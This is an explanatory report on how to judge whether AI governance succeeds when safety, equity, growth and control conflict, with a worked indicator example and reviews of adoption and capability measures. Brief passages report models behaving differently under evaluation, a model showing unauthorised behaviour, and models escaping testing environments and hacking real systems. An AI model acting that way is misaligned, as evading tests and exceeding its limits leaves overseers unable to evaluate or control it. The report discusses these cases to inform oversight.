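# Measuring the success of AI governance when safety, equity and growth conflict

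## What it means for AI governance to succeed

AI governance consists of the laws, public policies, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes binding statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, voluntary pledges between companies, and a laboratory's internal rules for deciding when a new model is ready for release. A governance measure succeeds if it brings the world closer to some goal than it would otherwise have been. This definition is hard to apply because governments pursue several goals, and a rule that helps with one can set back another.

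### The four goals

Most disputes turn on capability growth, safety, equity and control.

Capability means what AI systems can do, and it is usually measured by tests or completed work. People who press for its growth generally want the economic gains they expect from it, so they count investment and adoption too. The Trump administration presses hardest. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the US government's page on its own policy, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and lists accelerating innovation as the first of its three pillars. Some economists also make a case for growth. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, by Bellon, Deb and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, applies a model of how firms adopt technology to the British economy. It estimates that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could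 together raise the output gains by two thirds. Because the estimate combines both reforms, it does not show how much regulation alone reduces those gains.

Safety means a low probability and low severity of harm from AI, including rare catastrophes. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all publicly called for more safety and said that development needed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market at the time, and some officials are wary of the companies' mixed motives. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into several AI companies that autumn. He also warned against letting corporations use safety worries to lobby for rules that would work as a "moat" against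 competitors, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts.

Equity is how fairly the benefits and harms of AI fall across groups, regions and countries. India has been a prominent voice on equity between countries. In The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi calls for technology that is "global" rather than merely "national". Within countries, the worry is largely about work. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, the British minister said that only one in ten young people believe society will share the benefits of AI fairly. Companies have begun to respond. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. In Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their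 wealth*, Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the pledge but found it "all so abstract".

Control has two parts: people's practical ability to understand, correct and stop AI systems, and the ability of public authorities to enforce rules on them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made control the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposes four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. President Trump, by contrast, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Control and safety can each exist without the other. A system may do no harm for years although nobody could stop it if it did,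 and a government with complete power over AI could use that power to hurt people.

### One rule, from budget to harm

Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring every company to let a national institute test its new AI models before release and to repair any dangerous fault the institute finds. A year later, a minister wants to know whether the law worked. The answer depends on what evidence the minister examines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, assesses regulation in general through a chain of indicators: whether formal requirements exist, whether governments carry them out, whether regulation improves as a result, and whether the desired outcomes occur.

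The invented law starts with inputs, meaning the money, staff, legal powers and access that the state provides. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) points out that a policy can be "on the books" with few resources behind it. The US testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. The British institute's budget pays for testers, but companies still decide what those testers see. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but in September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it a chance to do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked both companies to keep further models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

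An output is what a policy directly produces, here the institute's tests and reports. Outputs are easy to count, but outsiders may learn little from them even when they are real. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, companies can choose to let federal officials examine their most advanced models as much as 30 days ahead of a release. The White House kept the testing framework secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither officials nor companies had to publish results or say who took part. As a result, outsiders could not tell whether the tests were demanding or lenient.

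Older rules show a similar gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the economist Amartya Sen, who uses *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what those institutions deliver to people. The paper cites research on New York City's bias audits, which found that the city had established compliance with the procedure but left other mechanisms to fix any bias. It also cites a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements, though some of the others may have been implemented out of public view.

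Companies then have to behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The invented law is supposed to lead to decisions like this. But a company could also respond by coaching its model to pass the test. Some models even behave differently under evaluation than in ordinary use, a problem that the measurement specialist Elham Tabassi raised at an event described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan). The institute might then approve a model without having seen how it ordinarily behaves.

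The outcome is the change the parliament wanted, which is fewer serious harms, and even perfect compliance might not achieve it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. A duty that applies at release does not cover a model still inside the company. When Anthropic delayed a model that November, it also limited its own employees' use of the model, which the invented law would not have required.

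The minister also needs a number for "serious harms", but nobody observes all of them. The usual proxy, or measurable stand-in, is a count of the incidents that people report to public databases. In two large databases the count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index figures that Zweifel-Keegan gives. If the invented law had begun on 1 January 2025, its baseline, the value before the policy started, would be 233, and the law would look like a failure. It may have been one, but people also used AI more in 2025 and may have reported more of what went wrong. The relevant comparison is with the counterfactual, the number of reports that 2025 would have brought without the law. If that number is 450, the law prevented 88 reports. If it is 340, there were 22 more reports with the law than without it. No database records the counterfactual, so evaluators have to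 estimate it.

Claims that a law produced good outcomes need the same care. If the law had come into force in August 2026, the minister could have credited it with the OpenAI and Anthropic delays, even though both companies chose to delay without any such law.

### How the goals conflict

Two goals sometimes compete for the same limited resource. The clearest example is compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models. A chip running a safety experiment cannot train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic wants the public to be able to follow such allocations, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI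 development inside frontier labs* lists them among three things to track.

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers as well as from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to keep the total risk of catastrophe low while capping how much service customers lose and how late any new capability may arrive. Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays better models for customers.

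In Gan's model, whether safety work should take compute only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid progress ends. Above a certain threshold, customers alone should give up the compute, and below it capability research should contribute as well. Where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a rule that takes compute from customers early on cuts the chance to 51 percent. Where the chance starts at 25 percent, the rule cuts it to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model is more useful for showing who gives up compute than for its percentages. Much of the conflict in the model is between safety and people's present use of AI, which a measure of capability alone would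 not capture.

Rules can also cause delays. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. CBS News reported that Trump had called off an earlier signing of the testing order for fear of slowing innovation. The harm from a delay depends partly on rivals. In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. The measured harm also depends on the period chosen, since a six-week delay can spoil a company's quarter but barely affect a three-year figure.

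An average can also hide a group's loss. Suppose that AI raises the yearly pay of 90 workers by £1,000 each and cuts the pay of 10 others by £5,000 each. Average pay rises by £400, which counts as a success if only growth is measured. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) reports potential gains for US productivity growth and the federal debt but "limited visibility into impacts on the labor market", where such losses would occur. Similarly, a benefits office could cut its overall error rate while serving some groups worse. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that learned from old administrative records can direct errors toward groups that already face barriers to public services.

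### Where the goals help each other

The most common argument that safety and growth are compatible is that people use what they trust, so safety raises adoption. There is some evidence for this, but it is thin. In a survey in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Zweifel-Keegan summarises, more organisations than the year before said that their responsible-AI policies had improved business outcomes (up 7 percentage points) and customer trust (up 4). The share reporting a drop in AI incidents rose by 8 points. But these are managers' impressions of their own policies, and a well-run firm may have both good policies and contented customers without one causing the other. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats legitimacy and trust as outcomes distinct from productivity. That seems wise, because evaluators who measure them separately can check whether they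 rise together.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that people judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it is on time and has not crashed in "who knows how long". Safety is part of what an airline sells, but the comparison is weak because everybody hears about a plane crash, while AI safety is harder to see. According to the AI Index, nearly every leading AI developer publishes detailed results on capability tests, but reporting on responsible-AI tests "remains spotty", so customers cannot reward safety where developers do not report it.

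Lawmakers can also design a rule so that it serves several goals at once. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, because such pauses give companies a reason to build safer technology. Under such a rule, a company can get to its next model fastest by working on the safeguard. Training in AI skills might similarly serve both growth and equity. Bellon and colleagues count skills among the bottlenecks to growth, and teaching them to more people would presumably spread the gains, depending on who gets the training.

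### Why a verdict is hard

Most of the rules are new, and governments keep changing them. The EU's bans on certain AI practices have applied only since February 2025, and the EU has already postponed several duties for high-risk systems. In the United States, a 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to tell people about their use of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement, as Gaikwad and colleagues describe, dropped both duties in April 2025, before anyone could have learned much about their effects. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026.

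Effects also take time to show, and officials cannot always wait for them. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the "evidence dilemma" of the International AI Safety Report, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Good results with today's models also may not hold for later ones. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

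The worst harms are rare, so their absence is hard to interpret. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and that a law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. Because five such years are likely in either case, they provide almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

Jurisdictions also have different goals. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of seven countries and the EU, which differ widely. The EU puts binding duties on high-risk systems, Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance and public disclosure rather than penalties for private firms, and the US plan of July 2025 aims for leadership and fewer barriers. The comparison scores the provisions in government documents, not enforcement or outcomes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that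 quantitative scoring makes policies comparable but obscures the trade-offs, and calls for evaluators to be open about their value choices. Suppose the invented law delays three models by six weeks each and prevents two serious incidents. An official who prioritizes winning a race with China could call that a failure, and one who prioritizes human control could call it a success, even if both have the facts right.

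## Turning goals into indicators

Officials with different priorities can write down which quantities will count as evidence of success, so that they argue about it before the results come in. Each quantity is an indicator, with a definition, a unit and a data source. If officials leave the choice until the end, whoever writes the report can pick the figures that came out well.

### From a goal to a number

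For example, when a benefits office starts using an AI system to help decide claims, the first step is to state the goal that people who qualify for a benefit should receive it. The second is to name the change that would show progress, which here is a fall in the number of eligible people refused. Naming this change before looking at the data keeps the office from starting with whatever its computers already record, such as the number of claims processed.

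The third step, choosing something observable, is difficult because the office's records don't show which refusals were wrong. The office could count successful appeals, but many people never appeal, and Gaikwad and colleagues point out that a claimant who does not know AI was involved has little reason to raise its role. A better choice is the judgment of experienced caseworkers who recheck a random sample of claims without knowing what the office decided.

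The fourth step is to settle the details, starting with the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year, 75,000 of them from eligible people. Before the AI system arrives, the office refuses 20,000 claims, 2,400 of them wrongly. In the first year with the system, it refuses 25,000, 2,750 of them wrongly. Wrongful refusals have fallen from 12 to 11 percent of all refusals but risen from 3.2 to 3.7 percent of eligible claimants, and 350 more people go without money that the state owes them. The number of eligible claimants is the better denominator, because the goal is about eligible people.

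The office also has to decide where the figures will come from, how often to publish them and who is responsible for them. It should measure the baseline before it switches the system on. If it forgets, it can sometimes work out the baseline by rechecking old files, provided it kept them.

Published frameworks contain similar lists. Under Prabhakar and colleagues' measurability criterion, a policy should state its objective, baseline, indicator and reporting period, and assign a body to collect or publish the result. Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, defines an auditable metric by its definition, data source, frequency and threshold. The first list lacks a threshold, the level at which somebody has to act, and Meng's definition does not make anyone responsible for the metric. The benefits office needs both a threshold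 and a responsible person or body, since a rate of 3.7 percent will not lead to action if nobody has decided what rate is too high or who must respond.

### Testing a candidate

An indicator can have all of these details and still be useless. Since December 2020 the US government has required its agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) argue in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, an article from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, that the number of uses is the wrong measure of success. They say governments should measure whether people get faster, fairer and more reliable access to services, with indicators such as shorter waits and fewer wrongful denials. The table compares the count of AI uses with the benefits office's indicator.

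| | Number of AI tools | Eligible people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better public services | People who qualify receive the benefit |
| Numerator | Uses of AI that the agency lists | Eligible claimants whom the office refused |
| Denominator | None | All eligible claimants |
| Source | The agency's own inventory | Blind recheck of a random sample |
| Frequency | Yearly | Quarterly, with a yearly comparison |
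| Owner | The agency | An auditor outside the office |
| Baseline | Last year's count | 3.2 percent |

An indicator has to pass six tests, and the first is validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes validity as whether observations support the interpretation people want to give them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about testing AI systems, divides validity into parts that also apply to policies. Content validity means the measure covers the whole concept, not just an easy part of it. Criterion validity means it agrees with an outside standard. A valid measure should also correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones.

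The tool count does badly on all of these. An agency's total can double because it bought useful software, bought useless software, or filled in the form more carefully. The refusal rate does better, and the office could check it against what appeal judges decide in the same cases. But it leaves out people who give up before applying, so the office needs a second indicator for them. Sidhu and Merluzzi report that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard.

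Failures of validity can also be hard to notice. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. If the caseworkers who recheck claims follow the same outdated guidance as the AI system, they will confirm its mistakes. An output can follow the rules and still be wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) scores AI outputs separately on whether they match an institution's policy and whether they rest on good evidence, and the two scores diverged in 51 percent of cases.

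Reliability, the second test, means that two people measuring the same thing get the same answer. Raw agreement makes the refusal rate look more reliable than it is, because two caseworkers who each find 88 percent of refusals correct would agree on about 79 percent of the files by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by one minus chance agreement. If the caseworkers agree on 95 percent of files, kappa is (0.95 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.76. At 85 percent agreement it drops to 0.29, and the office should rewrite its instructions before it publishes anything. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for scores on an ordered scale, and want evaluators to compute it before they discuss their differences.

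High reliability doesn't make a measure valid. Meng had three automated coders score 353 sentences from guidance on AI and children by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Their agreement scores were between 0.93 and 1.0, where 1 is complete agreement. This isn't very surprising, because the coders used the same set of rules with stricter or looser thresholds. Their results had correlations of only 0.21 and 0.40 with signs of auditing and accountability in outside documents. The comparison covered just ten topics, and Meng treats the correlations as exploratory.

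Sensitivity, the third test, is the ability to detect a change of the size that matters. For the refusal rate, it conflicts with cost, the fifth test, because detecting smaller changes requires rechecking more files. If caseworkers recheck 400 refusals in each year, the estimated change in wrongful refusals has a margin of error of about 1,000 either way, so the office would probably miss the real change of 350. Rechecking 4,000 a year cuts the margin to about 315, which is just enough to detect it. At an hour a file, that takes a little over two full-time staff, plus the time to recheck some approvals and estimate how many claimants were eligible.

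Timeliness also conflicts with sensitivity. A quarterly figure comes soon enough for the office to fix a fault, but its sample is a quarter the size of an annual one, so only a large change will be detectable. The tool count is cheap and quick to produce, which must be part of its appeal.

The last test is resistance to manipulation. People judged by a number tend to improve the number, and a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). An agency can raise its tool count by listing one chatbot as five uses. The refusal rate is harder to fake if an outside auditor draws the sample, though the office could still leave difficult claims undecided for months instead of refusing them. Publishing waiting times alongside the rate would reveal such delays.

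The inventories are still useful, because an auditor cannot sample the decisions of a system that nobody has listed. But a longer list does not necessarily mean a better service.

Sidhu and Merluzzi's example of success needs the same scrutiny. Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the occupational licences that nurses and contractors need to start work. It issued 35 percent more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, with an estimated wage gain of $54 million. These results are much closer to what the public wants than a list of software. But the number of licences issued doesn't measure waiting time, which was the complaint, and more applicants or more staff could also have raised it. A better indicator would have been the median number of days from a complete application to a decision, compared with the same figure for an earlier year.

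*Statement 12* of the Australian government's standard for AI in public agencies also warns that relying on one metric can lead to false confidence. Agencies must pick several metrics that complement each other, identify the limits of each, and document the trade-offs between them. The statement lists eleven kinds to consider, including productivity, bias and how quickly staff react when a system needs human control. It covers individual AI systems rather than whole policies, but the benefits office could follow it as written.

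### How existing frameworks choose

Most published frameworks for judging AI policy are still proposals. The one by Prabhakar and colleagues has a clear rule for deciding which items to include. They start from a concern that is too broad to score, such as the misuse of AI models, and turn it into questions that can be answered from public documents, such as what testing a policy requires and who is responsible for it. They split an item when it joins features that can differ in practice. For example, they score a rule's detail and legal force separately because a very detailed rule can have no legal force. They merge items that would need the same evidence or count one provision twice.

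This leaves 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion is measurability, which evaluators score from 1 to 5 based on whether a policy has quantifiable objectives, provisions for collecting data, and performance metrics. Under the scoring rules, a score of 1 means that evaluators searched properly and found no provision. If they couldn't determine whether one existed, perhaps because documents were unavailable or couldn't be translated reliably, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average.

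Nobody has yet applied the whole rubric to a country's complete set of policies. The worked scores so far cover only one item, legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. A high mark for measurability would only mean that a government has a written plan for measurement.

Meng proposes a minimum set of metrics for services that use AI with children. Every requirement in the UNICEF guidance would need at least one metric of each of three types:

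- Process metrics cover what the service does, such as the share of systems that go through a child rights impact assessment.
- Outcome metrics cover what happens to children, such as the rate of adverse events.
- Remedy metrics cover what the service does after something goes wrong, such as the share of errors it corrects and how often they recur.

Each metric also needs a data source, a sampling frequency and a baseline. Officials are most likely to forget the remedy metric. In the benefits office, it might be the share of wrongly refused claimants who get their money within 30 days. An office could improve greatly on that measure, and claimants would notice, even if its refusal rate stayed the same.

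No children's service has tried the minimum set. Meng has tried a way of scoring the UNICEF text for gaps, where 5 is the worst. The gap in indicators was widest for transparency, accountability and explainability, at 4.9, and narrowest for child safety, at 3.88. Given the weak correlations with outside documents, the ranking is useful for little more than deciding what to read more closely.

The Global Index on Responsible AI has gone much further in practice. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for the second edition, which has 38 indicators and, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. The team drew the indicators from a review of governance frameworks and consultations with regional partners and researchers, and a scientific advisory committee reviewed the changes since the first edition.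 Researchers look for evidence of policies, government initiatives and civil society work on subjects such as human oversight, labour protection and access to redress. The researchers also penalise governments that deploy AI systems with unacceptable risks.

Two editions show that people can collect this kind of evidence worldwide. They don't show that AI harms fewer people in high-scoring countries, because most of the indicators record whether governance measures exist. The indicators also have gaps. Adeleke and colleagues match them to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics but have none for two of its policy areas: health and social well-being, and development and international cooperation.

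Ready-made measures of harm are concentrated on a few ethical principles. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to check whether AI systems follow ethical principles. About 90 percent of the measures covered fairness (367 measures), transparency, privacy or trust. Seven other principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, shared 79.

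Researchers also tended to look for the same few hazards, such as a model making more errors for one group than another. All the measures of harm to society at large were about environmental damage or people's inability to understand a system, and none covered cultural, economic or political harm. Most measures overall examined the model or its output, and far fewer examined how people interact with the system. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9 percent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result.

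This review searched computing research up to August 2023, so it shows what researchers had proposed by then but gives little evidence of what regulators use now. It also leaves out the surveys and administrative records that a benefits office would rely on. But regulators do borrow from this research, according to Rismani and colleagues. They attribute much of the pattern to convenience, precedent and the available tools. A fairness score for a model's output can be calculated from a dataset in an afternoon, but finding out whether people lost their homes after a wrongful refusal requires asking them.

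Some designers do plan to test their indicators. A different paper with the same main title, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), sets out an AI Pluralism Index covering participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. Its transparency scores should correlate with outside transparency ratings, but not perfectly, or the index would be redundant. Two people separately code a sample of the evidence, and each release includes the share of indicators for which the coders found any evidence. Other frameworks could report this share with almost no extra work.

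### Who chooses

Different people would pick different indicators for the benefits office. A finance ministry might prefer the number of ineligible claims that the office stops, which rises from 17,600 to 22,250 in the invented figures. Sidhu and Merluzzi hold that a system that wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed, however much more fraud it catches. A finance minister could answer that stopping 4,650 more ineligible claims is worth something too. Each indicator may be valid for its own goal, but no statistical test can show which goal matters more, so it matters who chooses the indicators.

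Gaikwad and colleagues use the term "standing gap" for a common problem, the difference between the publics that a governance document names and the people who serve as members, witnesses or drafters. A Georgia study committee on AI described a public of citizens, students, workers and patients, but its members were senators and experts from universities and industry. Washington state's legislature left Native American tribes off its AI task force, and the attorney general's office later added advisory groups to make up for it. Kentucky's task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, among others.

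The fullest evidence comes from North Carolina, where Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the council that wrote the state's AI plan. Several saw gaps in who was represented. One said, "The big gap is the average North Carolinian." Another noted that there were no activists, no young people, and nobody to speak for communities that might oppose a data centre nearby. A third reported hearing more from vendors than from constituents.

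It is less certain how much this changes the choice of indicators. The interviews cover one state and include no residents, and each other state is represented by a single report. Gaikwad and colleagues say only that the gap occurs alongside certain patterns in the rules. In North Carolina's record, for example, enforceable remedies mostly target individual offenders and developers, while harms from the state's own AI are addressed with recommendations. Absence might still matter, because an official who has never waited for a benefit may not think to measure the wait.

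A government could turn the standing gap into an indicator by counting how many of the groups it names have a seat. That number would be reliable and easy to collect, but also easy to game, since one patient on a committee of twenty would count as closing the gap. A better indicator would record what the participants proposed and whether the final document adopted any of it.

Experts, ministers and the public can each help choose indicators. Experts, who chose them for most of the frameworks above, can spot invalid measures. One council member in North Carolina said the number of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) that data centres consume is "fairly meaningless" if they don't also report where their energy comes from. But experts also tend to favour what their own field already measures, as the 367 fairness measures suggest.

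Ministers can fund a measurement and compel agencies to supply the data, and voters can hold them responsible for the result. They also have the most to lose from a poor result. They tend to choose indicators that the administration can already produce. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, an inventory fits an existing office and its reporting routine, whereas a complaints process needs new staff and legal standing. The US inventories have survived every change of policy since 2020, while the duty to tell people about the use of AI lasted about a year. The method in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* would be a partial check on ministers, because it quantifies how strongly a policy emphasises each of its objectives. Readers could then see the mismatch if a law emphasises rights but its ministry publishes only adoption figures.

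The public has the least practice at choosing indicators. Most attempts to involve people in decisions about AI stop at informing or consulting them, according to research that Gaikwad and colleagues cite. North Carolina's plan recommends a feedback mechanism to "measure public sentiment", but officials will already have decided what to ask by the time people respond. Leaving the choice entirely to the public would also cause problems, because few claimants have time to debate which denominator a rate should use, and those who do may not be typical.

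The people affected are best placed to name the change that matters, which is the second step of the procedure. Experts can then find an observable measure of it and run the tests, and a minister can assign responsibility and a budget for it. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest four questions anyone can ask about a draft policy: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision. An official can use the first two to decide what to measure, and the last two would give a refused claimant a way to challenge the decision while the data are still being collected.

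## Measures of growth and capability, and the case against relying on them

Most of the AI figures governments publish measure growth or capability: how many companies use AI, how much money goes into it, how much time it saves, and how well models do on tests. Statistical offices and companies already collect many of these figures, so they are cheap and quick to report. Each leaves something out, and a government that turns one into a target may stop looking for what it omits.

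### Adoption

An adoption rate is the share of companies or people who use AI. It usually comes from a survey and depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the federal government in June 2026, gives several rates. About 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The rate among individuals is 37 percent, and nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized companies have experimented with generative AI. All of these could be correct, but a minister who saw only the 12 percent figure would worry more than one who saw only the figure for owners.

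Two of the Canadian adoption figures are inconsistent. The strategy puts adoption among small and medium-sized companies at about 8 percent, compared with 26 percent in Germany and 18 percent in France. It also says that such companies, including the very smallest, make up 99 percent of Canadian businesses. If 8 percent of them used AI, the rate for all businesses could not be higher than 9 percent, even if every large company used it. So the 8 percent and the 12 percent reported for all businesses must rest on different definitions, years or sets of companies. The discrepancy matters because the comparison with Germany and France is part of the argument for spending on adoption.

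An adoption rate also counts every company equally, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI. Suppose that a country has one company with 900 workers, which uses AI, and 99 companies with 10 workers each, which don't. Only 1 percent of companies use AI, but 48 percent of workers work for one that does. A company also counts as an adopter whether it runs its whole warehouse with AI or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot.

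### Investment

Spending on data centres and chips enters the economic statistics through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything that a country produces in a year. Statisticians usually add it up from the spending side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Canada for $1 billion, spending $600 million on imported chips and $400 million on Canadian builders and electricians. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes chips that Canada did not make, not because importing chips harms the economy. Quoting the full $1 billion as AI's contribution to Canadian output would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

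If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP again includes $400 million for it, but the contribution to growth is zero because growth is the change from one year to the next. An investment boom therefore has to keep getting bigger to keep adding to growth. GDP also makes no deduction for wear, which comes to $120 million a year if the chips last five years. And GDP in the year of construction is the same whether or not anybody ever uses the building.

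### Time saved

Investment figures show how much people spend on AI, but not how it affects their work. The easiest way to measure that effect is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook, in a trial whose official report is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or around two weeks of work a year, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, took this as proof that AI tools let civil servants focus on better support for the public.

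The 26 minutes a day came from the users' own estimates. Even Microsoft, which sells the tool, notes in its summary of the trial that the results "reflect self-reported experiences". If all 20,000 people saved that much time, the government would gain about 8,700 hours a day, the working time of nearly 1,200 people.

The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, looked more closely at its own part of the trial. It released its final report in September 2025, three months after the government-wide one (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Both reports cover the same tool in the same months, so the department's findings do not come from a later trial that overturned the first. The department took on the harder question of what happened to particular tasks and to its own productivity.

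Evaluators of a UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot found small time savings in most uses, with the largest in written work. Some other tasks took longer with Copilot, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. The evaluators "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity".

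Both results can be true, because productivity is output per hour of work. Twenty-six minutes is about 6 percent of a civil servant's day. If staff use that time to process more applications, output rises by about 6 percent. If they use it to check Copilot's slides or answer more internal emails, output doesn't change, even though those who report saving time are right.

The department's evaluation can't rule out a gain, though. About 70 percent of the licences went to volunteers, who were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Only about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data, and the evaluation had no counterfactual. It could easily have missed a gain of a few percent, especially since nobody counts the output of a policy team.

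A third evaluation, from the Department for Work and Pensions, did compare users with non-users. Arzilli, Lynch and Page, in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, estimate a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department did not hand out licences at random, used self-reported measures and had no data from before the trial. People who got a licence may have been faster workers to begin with. The three evaluations make it likely that Copilot saves some time on writing, but they don't provide an estimate that a finance ministry could safely extrapolate to the whole civil service.

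### Tests of capability

Other measures assess the AI systems rather than their users. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with answers that a computer can grade. Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, so that models that took different tests can be compared. After the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

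Points on a capability index have no natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, and neither corresponds to a known amount of useful work. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch AI found that three of the four capability metrics it examined had accelerated. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A possible reason is that companies had not been training their models for such conditions. If so, a capability index partly measures how well its tests match what companies currently train for.

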